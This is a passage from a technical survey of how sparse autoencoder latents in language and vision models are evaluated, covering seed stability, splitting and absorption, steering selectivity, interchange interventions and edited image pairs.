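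### When wrong latents agree

Changing the seed changes only the starting weights. The model, the text, the SAE design and the number of active latents stay the same, and any bias they introduce can push every run towards the same wrong answer. For example, in the toy case of Peng and colleagues, a tight limit on active latents produces the blends "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". That limit is the same for every seed, so both blends would look stable across seeds, as would a latent that merges two concepts that always occur together.

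The seed experiments are also easier to pass than they look, because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all presented the data in the same order in every run. Lim and colleagues expect that this makes their SAEs easier to match, but they have not tested whether the latents remain stable when the order changes. Checking whether a latent persists across different texts, sizes or SAE designs is a harder test than changing only the seed.

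Agreement is even less informative when people optimise for it. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among latents that remained in use, the share that met the strict criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active latents per input, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents remained in use. Roughly 600 latents were therefore shared, compared with at most about 330 before, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. Consistency can't show whether the penalty also removed concepts that somebody might need, just as UDR couldn't show whether the VAEs that had learned only a few factors were missing any that mattered.

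### When sound latents disagree

Agreement between runs can also be low when an SAE recovers the true features well. In one synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents to represent 80 true features. It recovered the true features with a score of 0.95, but the agreement score between two runs was only 0.77. The recovery score counts only the best latent for each true feature, while the agreement score also counts the 80 spare latents, which need not be the same in every run.

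A deeper problem is that when a concept occupies several dimensions, its latents may not match across runs even if every run captures the concept perfectly. Suppose that every run finds the plane containing the circle of weekdays and represents the circle with three evenly spaced latents, but at a random rotation. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 46 degrees, a latent from one run has a 76% chance of a match in another. The chance falls to 60% for four evenly spread latents in three dimensions, and to 9% for eleven in ten dimensions.

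The same calculation shows that a threshold of 0.7 is lenient in a plane, so latents with arbitrary directions would look fairly stable there. If several latents in each SAE from the synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues had lain entirely in the plane, most would have had a match, and the reappearance probability would have been well above 0.25. The SAEs probably also mixed in directions from outside the plane, so free rotation within it can't fully explain the result.

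For such concepts it makes more sense to compare the subspaces that groups of latents span. This requires knowing which latents belong together. Gerasimov and colleagues group all the unstable latents, which is too coarse to pick out a single concept. A recurring region of more than 450 dimensions could hold many concepts with several dimensions each, or a large number of rare spelling patterns, only some of which each SAE has room to represent.

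## Finding concepts that are split, absorbed or merged

A latent that reappears with every training seed may still cover only part of a concept or mix several. The three main kinds of mismatch are called splitting, absorption and composition.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Splitting means several latents share one concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with two latents for tokens that start with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase.

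Absorption means that a general latent stays inactive on some inputs that contain its concept because a more specific latent is active instead. Another SAE in the same study had a latent that was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which activated its own latent. Someone inspecting the general latent would be unlikely to notice this, because they would see only texts that activate it, and those all fit the description. The test by Tian and colleagues, which uses newly written texts, could reveal the gap but not which latent fills it.

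Composition means that one latent represents a combination of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger SAE can instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active per shape.

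Splitting lowers the DCI compactness score, and composition lowers the DCI disentanglement score. Absorption lowers both a little, because the latent for "short" now also encodes that the word starts with S.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose that a parent concept has direction *p* and a child concept has direction *c*, both of length 1 and at right angles. The child never occurs without the parent, so the data contain *p* alone and *p* + *c*, but never *c* alone. Two dictionaries reconstruct these vectors perfectly:

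| Input | Active latents if the directions are *p* and *c* | Active latents if the directions are *p* and *p* + *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only | first | first |
| Parent and child | first and second | second |

The second dictionary uses one fewer active latent whenever the child occurs. Training that rewards using few active latents therefore favours this dictionary, even though its first latent no longer tracks the parent.

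Chanin and colleagues show that a penalty on the total size of the latents also rewards *partial* absorption. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the share of the parent's direction that the child's latent takes over. The second decoder direction is then *c* + δ*p*, and the encoder of the first latent subtracts δ from its value when the child is present. The reconstruction of an input with both concepts is

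$$(1-\delta)\,p + 1\cdot(c + \delta p) = p + c$$

This is correct for any δ, but the total activity on such an input is 2 − δ, so the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. If the decoder directions must have length 1, as in many SAEs, the total still falls, from 2 to 1.41. A TopK SAE limits the *number* of active latents, so partial absorption has no advantage there. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *C²R* that the count drops from two to one at full absorption.

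If the child sometimes occurred alone, the second latent would add the parent's direction where it doesn't belong, and the reconstruction would get worse. Composition doesn't require one concept to always occur with the other, but it uses more latents, nine instead of six in the example with coloured shapes. Absorption uses no extra latents, so it can happen in an SAE of any size.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this using four true features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made the second feature occur only with the first. The first latent no longer responded when the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of both features. The other two latents were unaffected.

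### The first-letter test

To measure absorption in a real language model, one needs a parent concept with many children and reliable labels. Chanin and colleagues use the first letter of a token, which a program can label without error. Their test has seven steps:

1. Give the model a prompt with a few tokens and their first letters, followed by a new token, and record the activation vector at the new token.
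2. For each letter, train a probe on the activation vectors to predict whether the token starts with it. The probe serves as a reference for what the vectors encode.
3. Find the letter's main latents with a *k*-sparse probe, which is a probe that may use only *k* latents. To choose them, train a probe on all latents with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and keep the *k* latents with the largest weights. Then train an ordinary probe on those alone.
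4. Increase *k* one step at a time, starting from 1. If an additional latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, count it as part of a split.
5. Collect the tokens that the reference probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive.
6. For each of these tokens (or a sample of 200 if there are more), estimate how much setting each latent to zero would hurt the model's ability to name the letter. The token counts as absorbed if the most important latent exceeds the second by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
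7. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens starting with the letter that the reference probe classified correctly.

The effect in the sixth step is how much the correct letter's logit changes relative to the average logit of the other letters. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token.

For "short", the latent that took over had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent usually is on its tokens, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. This effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before setting it to zero, so the latent did supply the first letter.

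They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Changing the sparsity alone doesn't solve the problem, because the letter latents missed many tokens at low L0 and activated on many wrong ones at high L0.

The thresholds come from looking at examples, so the exact rates are somewhat arbitrary. The split count also depends on how reliable the probes are. The absorption rate is probably too low because it leaves out tokens where several latents share the absorbed direction or where a main latent is still weakly active. The test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the token to the position where it will answer.

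### Beyond spelling

First letters are unusually simple concepts because every token has exactly one, there are no borderline cases, and the narrower concepts under each letter are mostly single words. The test therefore doesn't show whether an SAE has a latent for "medical advice" that doesn't activate on advice about vaccines. Results also differ widely between models. Jin and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.147 for a BatchTopK SAE on Llama-3-8B and 0.007 for one on Qwen3-8B, with the same layer number and sparsity.

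*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) extended the test to ten families: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. It used SAEs on GPT-2 and natural occurrences of these words in a large text collection. The main measure is the average share of a concept's representation that comes from latents other than its main ones. Even the best ordinary SAE averaged 46.4%, so absorption isn't limited to spelling. But these families are still short lists of words, and nobody seems to have a comparable test for concepts that a word list can't define.

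The first-letter test also doesn't detect latents that merge unrelated concepts. Comparing a latent's activity across labelled concepts can reveal them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero if the latent's activity has the same distribution for two concepts and largest if the distributions don't overlap. In the paper, SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 separated concepts better than the models' neurons did.

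A demanding version of this comparison would use words with several meanings. If a latent described as "financial institutions" is equally active on "bank" in "the bank of a river", it may be tracking the word rather than the meaning. This test needs sentences labelled by word sense, and it can't detect merged concepts that don't share a word.

### Similar decoder directions

Merging and absorption can both leave traces in the decoder, which one can look for without labels. If one latent has direction *p* and another has absorbed it and points along *p* + *c*, their cosine similarity is 0.71. "Blue square" and "blue circle" have a similarity of 0.5 if all colours and shapes are at right angles. The simplest check is to find the most similar other direction for each latent *i* in the same SAE and take the average:

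$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j\neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here *d*<sub>i</sub> is the decoder direction of latent *i*. Jin and colleagues use this average to measure composition. A BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B scored 0.33.

A low score is weak evidence of a good dictionary, because random directions also score low. The expected score for 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions is about 0.09. Two SAE designs that penalise similar directions during training reached 0.10, which shows that the penalty works but not that each latent represents one concept.

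High similarity isn't always a fault either. A model may well represent "cat" and "dog" with similar directions, and an accurate SAE would then do the same. Lim and colleagues also found that latents with close neighbours were more likely to reappear across seeds, which would be surprising if most of these latents were artefacts.

Joint activity is another possible clue. Many methods treat one latent as the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can identify false parents. One latent was active on 20% of all tokens, so it looked like the parent of almost every other latent. Another, for expressions of time, seemed to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on the same tokens.

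Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to predict when the child latent is active, which requires no human labels, and check whether the decoder directions of both latents point the same way as the probe. This filters out both false parents. But a search that starts from joint activity will miss fully absorbed pairs, since the parent is inactive whenever the child is active. To find these pairs, Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for mismatches between encoder and decoder, because an absorbing latent's decoder adds the parent's direction, but its encoder doesn't respond to that direction. They caution that these mismatches can have other causes.

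### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues test what a larger SAE adds by inserting its latents into a smaller SAE trained on the same activations, a procedure they call stitching. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

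Trying every combination would take too long, so they use decoder similarity as a shortcut. For SAEs on GPT-2, a latent in the larger SAE counts as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, the threshold is 0.4. They chose both thresholds from the data. They add the new latents first, then link the remaining latents to their similar counterparts and swap each connected group as a whole.

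Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no counterpart in a smaller one with 768 latents. Retraining alone doesn't explain these new latents, because 94% of latents had a counterpart when the two SAEs were the same size. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responded to "make sure", and the smaller SAE reconstructed text with this phrase considerably worse than other text.

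When a latent in the small SAE is linked to several latents of the large SAE in a swapped group, it has probably split, and a large-SAE latent linked to several small-SAE latents may be a combination of them. Swapping in the larger SAE's groups almost always reduced the number of active latents, as one would expect if the larger SAE had learned combinations to keep fewer latents active.

### Taking latents apart with a second SAE

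Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE approximates each direction by combining a few simpler ones, called meta-latents. It had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for Android broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

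In a test of the decompositions, GPT-4o mini read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and tried to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. But the other four candidates were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what makes up a latent is missing from its decomposition.

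Many meta-latents resembled latents in a small SAE trained directly on the activations, and replacing the meta-latents with their nearest counterparts barely worsened the result. This supports the claim that large SAEs combine what small SAEs represent separately, but it doesn't prove that "Einstein" is an artificial combination. GPT-2 might use a single unit for Einstein whose direction happens to be close to those for science and Germany. A meta-SAE would break down the latent in the same way in either case.

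### SAE designs that aim to prevent these faults

The first portion of a Matryoshka SAE's dictionary also has to reconstruct the input on its own, so a general latent there can't leave gaps for a later, more specific latent to fill. OrtSAE, another design, penalises similar decoder directions.

C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, changes how training penalises activity. For each pair of latents with similar directions, it takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activity over a batch, then penalises the sum of the two roots. Suppose that a parent occurs on 25 inputs and its child on 5 of them, always at strength 1. Absorption lowers the ordinary penalty on total activity from 30 to 27.1, but it raises the sum of the roots from √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24 to √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63, so C²R's penalty discourages absorption.

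Jin and colleagues compared these designs on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token. The table gives averages over five seeds:

| SAE design | Average highest similarity | Absorption rate | Latents per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 1.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 1.07 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 1.06 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 1.04 |

All three newer designs clearly reduce absorption. Jin and colleagues describe C²R as the best on this measure, but the Matryoshka SAE has a lower rate here and on Llama-3-8B. They favor C²R because it reconstructs the activations slightly better. The designs hardly differ in the last column, where the gap between 1.10 and 1.04 is one or two extra latents over all 26 letters.

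One of their control experiments shows why relying on a single score is risky. When they applied the penalty to latents regardless of the angle between their directions, absorption fell to 0.052, slightly below the standard version's rate in that comparison, and the automated interpretation score rose to 0.987, the highest of all the variants. But reconstruction was much worse, with a score for preserving the model's predictions of 0.84 instead of 0.96.

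In a Tree SAE, each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can be active only when that parent is. This rules out full absorption between assigned pairs, but a latent can still absorb a concept from another latent that isn't its parent. On GPT-2, Cao and colleagues found that Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both had less splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs. The Tree SAE's rigid structure leaves many latents unused.

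Dalili and Mahdavi replace single latents with groups. Each group in their subspace SAE has six decoder directions, and the sparsity limit applies to the number of active groups, so a concept with several dimensions can use all six directions but count only once toward the limit. On GPT-2, the share of tokens whose first letter was fully absorbed was 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for BatchTopK, the best ordinary design. Matryoshka therefore brought no improvement over BatchTopK here, unlike in the other two studies. The benefit of a Matryoshka SAE seems to depend on training details that nobody has yet isolated.

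On the ten concept families, the subspace SAE reduced average absorption from 46.4% to 23.9%. The comparison favours the subspace SAE because a whole group of directions counts as one unit, while in the ordinary SAEs each unit is a single latent. With groups of two directions instead of six, absorption was 43.4%, almost as high as for the best ordinary SAE.

In a fairer comparison, each SAE could use up to six decoder directions to predict which member of a family a text mentioned, such as which weekday. The subspace SAE was right 86.2% of the time and the best ordinary SAE 68.9%, but the subspace SAE preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly less well and had a lower automated interpretation score.

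### When splitting is legitimate detail

A lower splitting score is an improvement only if splitting is a fault. Chanin and colleagues don't consider the two latents for L a problem, because both are easy to identify and separating capital from lowercase letters is useful for some purposes. Leask and colleagues go further and conclude that no SAE size is correct for every purpose, so users should choose the level of detail to suit their task.

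A single ReLU latent can't capture some concepts, because its flat boundary can't separate them from everything else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that several latents active together can enclose regions that none of them could pick out alone.

Dalili and Mahdavi show that a tight limit on active latents can force splitting. Suppose that a concept varies freely in *d* dimensions and at most *k* latents may be active for it, with *k* smaller than *d*. To reconstruct vectors of length *t* with an error of at most ε, an SAE needs at least

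$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where *C* doesn't depend on the error. With three dimensions and one active latent, halving the error quadruples this minimum. With *d* active latents, *d* directions are enough. In a synthetic test with a 16-dimensional concept, halving the number of active latents from 64 to 32 raised the number that carried most of the concept from about 32 to 647. Splitting of this kind reflects the limit on activity rather than any finer concepts in the model.

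Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a latent always form a concept, even if people have no word for it, and a latent is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. This definition is a useful reminder that an odd latent isn't necessarily a mistake, but it also makes "starts with S, except for *short*" a legitimate concept. A test should check whether the exception exists in the model or only in the SAE. Here it came from the SAE, because the model could still name the first letter of "short", and the experiment showed that it used the S direction to do so.

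In less obvious cases, one can first check whether the split latents together cover the concept by comparing a *k*-sparse probe on all of them with a probe on the full activation vectors. If the probe on the split latents misses inputs that the full probe detects, the concept is not cleanly divided among those latents.

Retraining with more active latents can show whether the split only served to keep fewer latents active. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, this brought back the missing parent concepts. A real split should also keep the same boundaries when the seed changes. The boundary between capital and lowercase letters would plausibly stay in place, but arbitrary cuts through a circle of weekdays may move.

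Even a complete and stable split may reflect the training text more than the model. If the model treats capital and lowercase L differently, changing the latent for capital L should affect its output differently from changing the latent for lowercase L.

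## Changing a latent or an input and measuring what else changes

Changing a latent's value can affect other concepts even when the latent is active on exactly the texts that contain one concept. The encoder determines when the latent is active, but the decoder direction determines what it adds to the activation vector, which may include information about other concepts. In the study by Chanin and colleagues, the latent for "short" was active only on that word, but its direction also supplied the information that the word starts with S. Later layers may also use one direction for several purposes.

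In an intervention called steering, researchers set a latent to a chosen value, run the rest of the model and compare the output with that of an unchanged run. This tests how the latent affects the output. To test what latents detect, researchers can change a single property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, and compare the latents before and after. A latent can pass either test and fail the other.

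### Steering latents with four labelled concepts

Mueller and colleagues computed the usual correlational scores and then steered with the same SAEs, so their results show how well such scores predict the effects of steering. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar. Each sentence has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), eleven values in all. They trained several types of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, including ReLU and TopK SAEs and a sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from the difference between two sentences' activation vectors.

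Disentanglement had been high and compactness low, so Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a single latent might change its own concept too little. They did not expect it to change other concepts much.

The steering test has four steps:

1. For each of the eleven values, find the latent whose activity correlates most with it.
2. Set this latent to five times its highest activity in the training data and decode. Add back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that any change in the output comes from steering.
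3. Run the rest of the model and use probes on the final layer to read off the log-odds of every value (its probability on a scale without limits).
4. Record the changes in a matrix *S*, where *S*<sub>ij</sub> is the change in value *j* after steering the latent for value *i*.

Two scores summarise the matrix. With *C*(*i*) for all values of the concept that *i* belongs to, they are

$$\text{Independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \notin C(i)} |S_{ji}|}, \qquad \text{Selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \notin C(i)} |S_{ij}|}$$

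Independence is low if latents for other concepts also change value *i*, and selectivity is low if the latent for *i* also changes other concepts. The sums leave out *i*'s own concept because changing one of its values should change the others. For example, making a text more scientific should make it less like news. Because of this exclusion, both scores can exceed 1.

The table shows the mean scores when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data:

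| SAE design | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unintended changes add up to about three and a half times the intended one. That sum covers seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is less than half as large as the intended effect. The sum also counts a shift in tense twice, once for past and once for present. A latent that changed all eleven values equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, so the latents favour their own concepts, but they control them much less cleanly than the disentanglement scores suggested. Some individual values did much better, with independence as high as 1.67.

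The result doesn't seem to come from choosing the wrong latents. Arad and colleagues had found that most latents that detect a concept in the input don't control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with latents chosen by how strongly they influenced the final probes, as estimated from gradients. Steering had larger effects, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

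The final probes don't seem to be the cause either. On ordinary sentences, they predicted their own concept accurately and did no better than chance on the others. However, this doesn't show how they behave on activations far outside the normal range, which steering at five times the maximum could produce. Weaker steering might have proportionally smaller side effects.

The experiment also used simple sentences and only four categorical concepts. It shows that steering can be unselective even when the correlational scores look good, but not how often this happens with the thousands of concepts in ordinary text.

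### Why latents that do not interact can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues tested whether the side effects arise because latents interfere with one another inside the model. They steered two latents at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activity, and compared the result with the sum of the latents' separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly (*R*² between 0.98 and 1.00), even when the concepts were strongly correlated in the training data. This suggests that interference does not explain the side effects. They call latents whose effects add in this way disjoint.

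Disjoint latents can still be unselective. Suppose the latent for science raises the log-odds of science by 1 and of positive sentiment by 2, while the latent for positive sentiment raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and of science by 0.5. If steering both latents raises the log-odds of science by 1.5 and of positive sentiment by 4, their effects are additive. But the science latent changes sentiment more than it changes science, so its selectivity is 0.5 if nothing else changes.

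Some linear algebra shows why additivity is such a weak requirement. If the rest of the network were linear, a probe for concept *j* would in effect take the dot product of the activation vector with some direction *w*<sub>j</sub>. Adding *s*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> to the vector then changes the probe's output by

$$s_1\,(w_j \cdot d_1) + s_2\,(w_j \cdot d_2)$$

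This equals the sum of the separate effects for any two directions, so even random directions would pass. Latent *i* is selective only if *w*<sub>j</sub> · *d*<sub>i</sub> is close to zero for every concept *j* that the latent should not affect.

Decoder directions at right angles don't guarantee that two latents affect different concepts. If *d*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0), *d*<sub>2</sub> = (0, 1) and the model reads sentiment along (0.6, 0.8), changing either latent changes sentiment. An SAE design that penalises similar decoder directions, such as OrtSAE, may therefore reduce overlap between latents without making them better for steering. Additivity is still useful because it lets one predict the effect of changing several latents together from the effects of changing each one alone.

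*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also finds that a single latent usually affects the output along several directions rather than one fixed direction, so steering it may also change the probabilities of related outputs. For latents involved in operations such as copying a word from the prompt, the direction of the effect changes with the word being copied, so adding one fixed vector may not be enough to control them.

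### Swapping one attribute of an entity

Setting a latent to five times its maximum can put the model in a state that no real input would produce. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by copying values from another input, a procedure called an interchange intervention. The benchmark has five types of entity, such as cities and verbs, whose attributes are known. For the 3,552 cities, these include country, continent and language.

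A researcher can test the latents for "continent" by running the model on a sentence about Tokyo and recording their values at the city's name. The researcher then runs the model on the question of which continent Paris is in, replaces the values of those latents with the ones from Tokyo, and checks whether the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia". The same replacement should not change the answer "French" when the question is which language people speak in Paris.

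The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to that of the other entity. The isolation score is the share of prompts about the remaining attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

The test mainly uses prompts that the model answers correctly. Leaving the model unchanged would therefore score about 50%, because the target never changes and everything else stays the same.

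On Llama2-7B, an SAE with 16,384 latents scored 48.6% for entities not seen in training and 46.8% for new prompt templates. Replacing the whole activation vector scored about 40%. The best method, which learned a subspace from labelled examples by training directly for both cause and isolation, scored 60.1% for the new entities and 65.6% for the new templates. Huang and colleagues used a probe to choose the SAE's latents, so the SAE also needed labels for this test.

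The SAE thus did no better than leaving the model alone would have. Its reconstruction error may partly explain this, since it can change an answer even if no latent changes. The SAE was also an early ReLU design, trained on only 100,000 sentences per entity type, so the score is weak evidence about newer designs.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Changing the country also tended to change the language, and latitude and longitude were hard to separate too, while language and continent were easier. The same pairs were hard for all five methods trained with labels, so the difficulty probably lies in the model rather than in any one method.

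A low isolation score is not always evidence against a latent. If an edit makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model should also place Paris in Asia, but that second change can lower the score. An auditor needs to decide which changes count as side effects before interpreting the score.

### Dictionaries built from labels as a reference

A score such as 48.6% is hard to judge without knowing what a good dictionary could achieve on the same model and task. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) therefore built a reference dictionary from labels. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the correct answer is "Anna". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice and the order in which the two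 names first appear.

For every value *v* of an attribute, the reference dictionary contains one vector, the average activation over all prompts with this value minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_v = \operatorname{mean}\big(a(p) : p \text{ has value } v\big) - \operatorname{mean}\big(a(p)\big)$$

A prompt's activation vector is approximately the sum of the overall average and the three vectors that apply to the prompt. To change "Anna" to "Maria", one subtracts the vector for "Anna" and adds the one for "Maria". In more than 80% of cases, GPT-2 predicted the same token after these edits as it did after its complete activation vectors were replaced with those from the edited prompt. Averages work here because the attributes are independent in the generated prompts. Makelov and colleagues recommend a regression for other data.

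An SAE may represent the same information with different units, so requiring one latent per name would be unfair. Makelov and colleagues instead take a prompt and a counterpart that differs only in the attribute of interest. They search for at most *k* latents to remove from the original activation vector or add from the counterpart's, so that the result is as close as possible to the counterpart's vector. The search can pick different latents for every prompt, and nobody has to interpret them. Since replacing everything would always succeed, they also measure how much of the reconstruction the edit removes.

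Editing two to six latents in SAEs trained on prompts from this task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that occurs once. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often required edits to 32 or more latents, and edits of that size sometimes removed nearly the whole reconstruction. Editing these web-text SAEs controlled GPT-2 about as well as editing SAEs trained on the task with fixed, random decoder directions. Control was this poor even though many latents in the web-text SAEs had clear interpretations in terms of the names and their order.

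However, the result depends on the type of SAE. In the published version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) report that newer designs, including TopK SAEs, are competitive with the reference dictionary in both disentanglement and control. The task is still narrow, with three known attributes and one small model.

The reference dictionary also helped explain a gap in what the SAEs learned. At one place in GPT-2, the activation vectors encode both the name that occurs once and the name that occurs twice, and removing either affects the answer about equally. SAEs trained with a wide range of settings learned latents for many of the names that occur once but few latents for the names that occur twice. The vectors for the names that occur once are slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs learned more latents for the names that occur twice. A concept can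 therefore affect the model's answer and still be missing from an SAE's dictionary because it occurs alongside a concept with a slightly longer vector.

### Matching one concept to several latents

The remaining experiments change the input instead of the latents. If a concept is spread over several latents, the experimenter must first decide which of them should respond. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) select these latents with a method they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP). It treats each latent as either on or off for each image and builds a small set of latents that together predict a labelled attribute.

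Suppose there are ten images of birds, and the first five show a striped breast. Three latents are candidates. F0.5 is a variant of F1 that weights precision more than recall.

| Latent | Active on images | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| C | 4, 5, 8 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Matching with a single latent by F1 would choose B. FBMP proceeds as follows:

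1. Choose the latent with the highest F0.5, which is A.
2. Remove the images that A covers from the target, which leaves images 4 and 5.
3. Choose the latent that best fits what is left. C has an F0.5 of 0.71 for these two images and B only 0.33, so C joins the set.
4. Count the set as active if *any* of its latents is active. A and C together are active on images 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, which raises F1 from 0.75 to 0.91.
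5. Stop when another latent no longer improves F1 or the set reaches its maximum size, which is three by default. Here no target images are left, so the set stays at two.

The latents in a set combine by OR. (The paper's formula for the overall score shows AND, which contradicts the algorithm. With AND, A and C would match no image.) Preferring precision makes sense because other latents can match the images that a narrow latent misses, but they cannot remove a broad latent's false positives.

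FBMP combines latents by OR, so it works for a concept that an SAE has divided among different kinds of images, such as striped breasts on sparrows and on warblers. Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with a "striped belly" that splits into one latent for stripes and one for bellies, but FBMP can't recover a concept whose parts must occur together. An OR of these two latents would also include every plain belly and every striped wing.

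### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

Even a latent that matches a concept well may be responding to something that usually appears with it. In one SAE, the latent that best matched "sports ball" was most active on four photographs of tennis, one of which showed no ball. One could test whether this latent responds to the ball or to the scene by removing the ball from a tennis photograph and checking whether the latent stays active.

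Such pairs are hard to produce in language because, as *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) notes, changing only one concept in natural text is difficult. The paper uses pairs such as "adding" and "adds" for 27 concepts. Klotz and colleagues instead used an image-editing model to produce pairs of photographs. One collection has 2,933 pairs of birds that differ in an attribute such as a solid or spotted breast. The other has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which the edit removes one kind of object.

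They match latents to attributes on the original datasets and then test the matched sets on the pairs. For each pair, δ is 1 if a set switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it doesn't change. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) compares the average δ for the attribute that the edit adds with the average for the one it removes:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \operatorname{mean}(\delta_{\text{add}}) - \operatorname{mean}(\delta_{\text{rem}})$$

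A perfect score is 2 for the birds, where every edit replaces one attribute with another, but 1 for the scenes, because those edits only remove objects. So scores from the two collections are not directly comparable.

As a sanity check, Klotz and colleagues also scored an untrained SAE and random activations. TAPAScore fell almost to zero for both, and the matching scores also fell clearly. The monosemanticity score by Pach and colleagues, averaged over all latents, changed little. A third measure, based on whether images keep the same neighbours after the SAE transforms their vectors, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The average monosemanticity score can't show that an SAE has learned anything, though the score may still be useful for single latents, which it was designed for.

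TAPAScore does not penalize sets that respond to the wrong edit, so Klotz and colleagues measured these responses separately. For attributes that the edit should not have changed, the average absolute change was 0.12 for scenes and 0.21 for birds. A set can only be on or off, so about one in five sets for those bird attributes switched state, though Klotz and colleagues describe both averages as low. The image editor may have caused some of these changes, and others may come from attributes that share a latent, such as yellow head and yellow throat.

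### Larger dictionaries match better but respond less cleanly

Klotz and colleagues trained four SAE designs with 128 to 4,096 latents on vectors from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. Even an untrained SAE matches the labels better by chance when there are more latents to choose from, so they subtracted the untrained SAE's score from each trained SAE's score.

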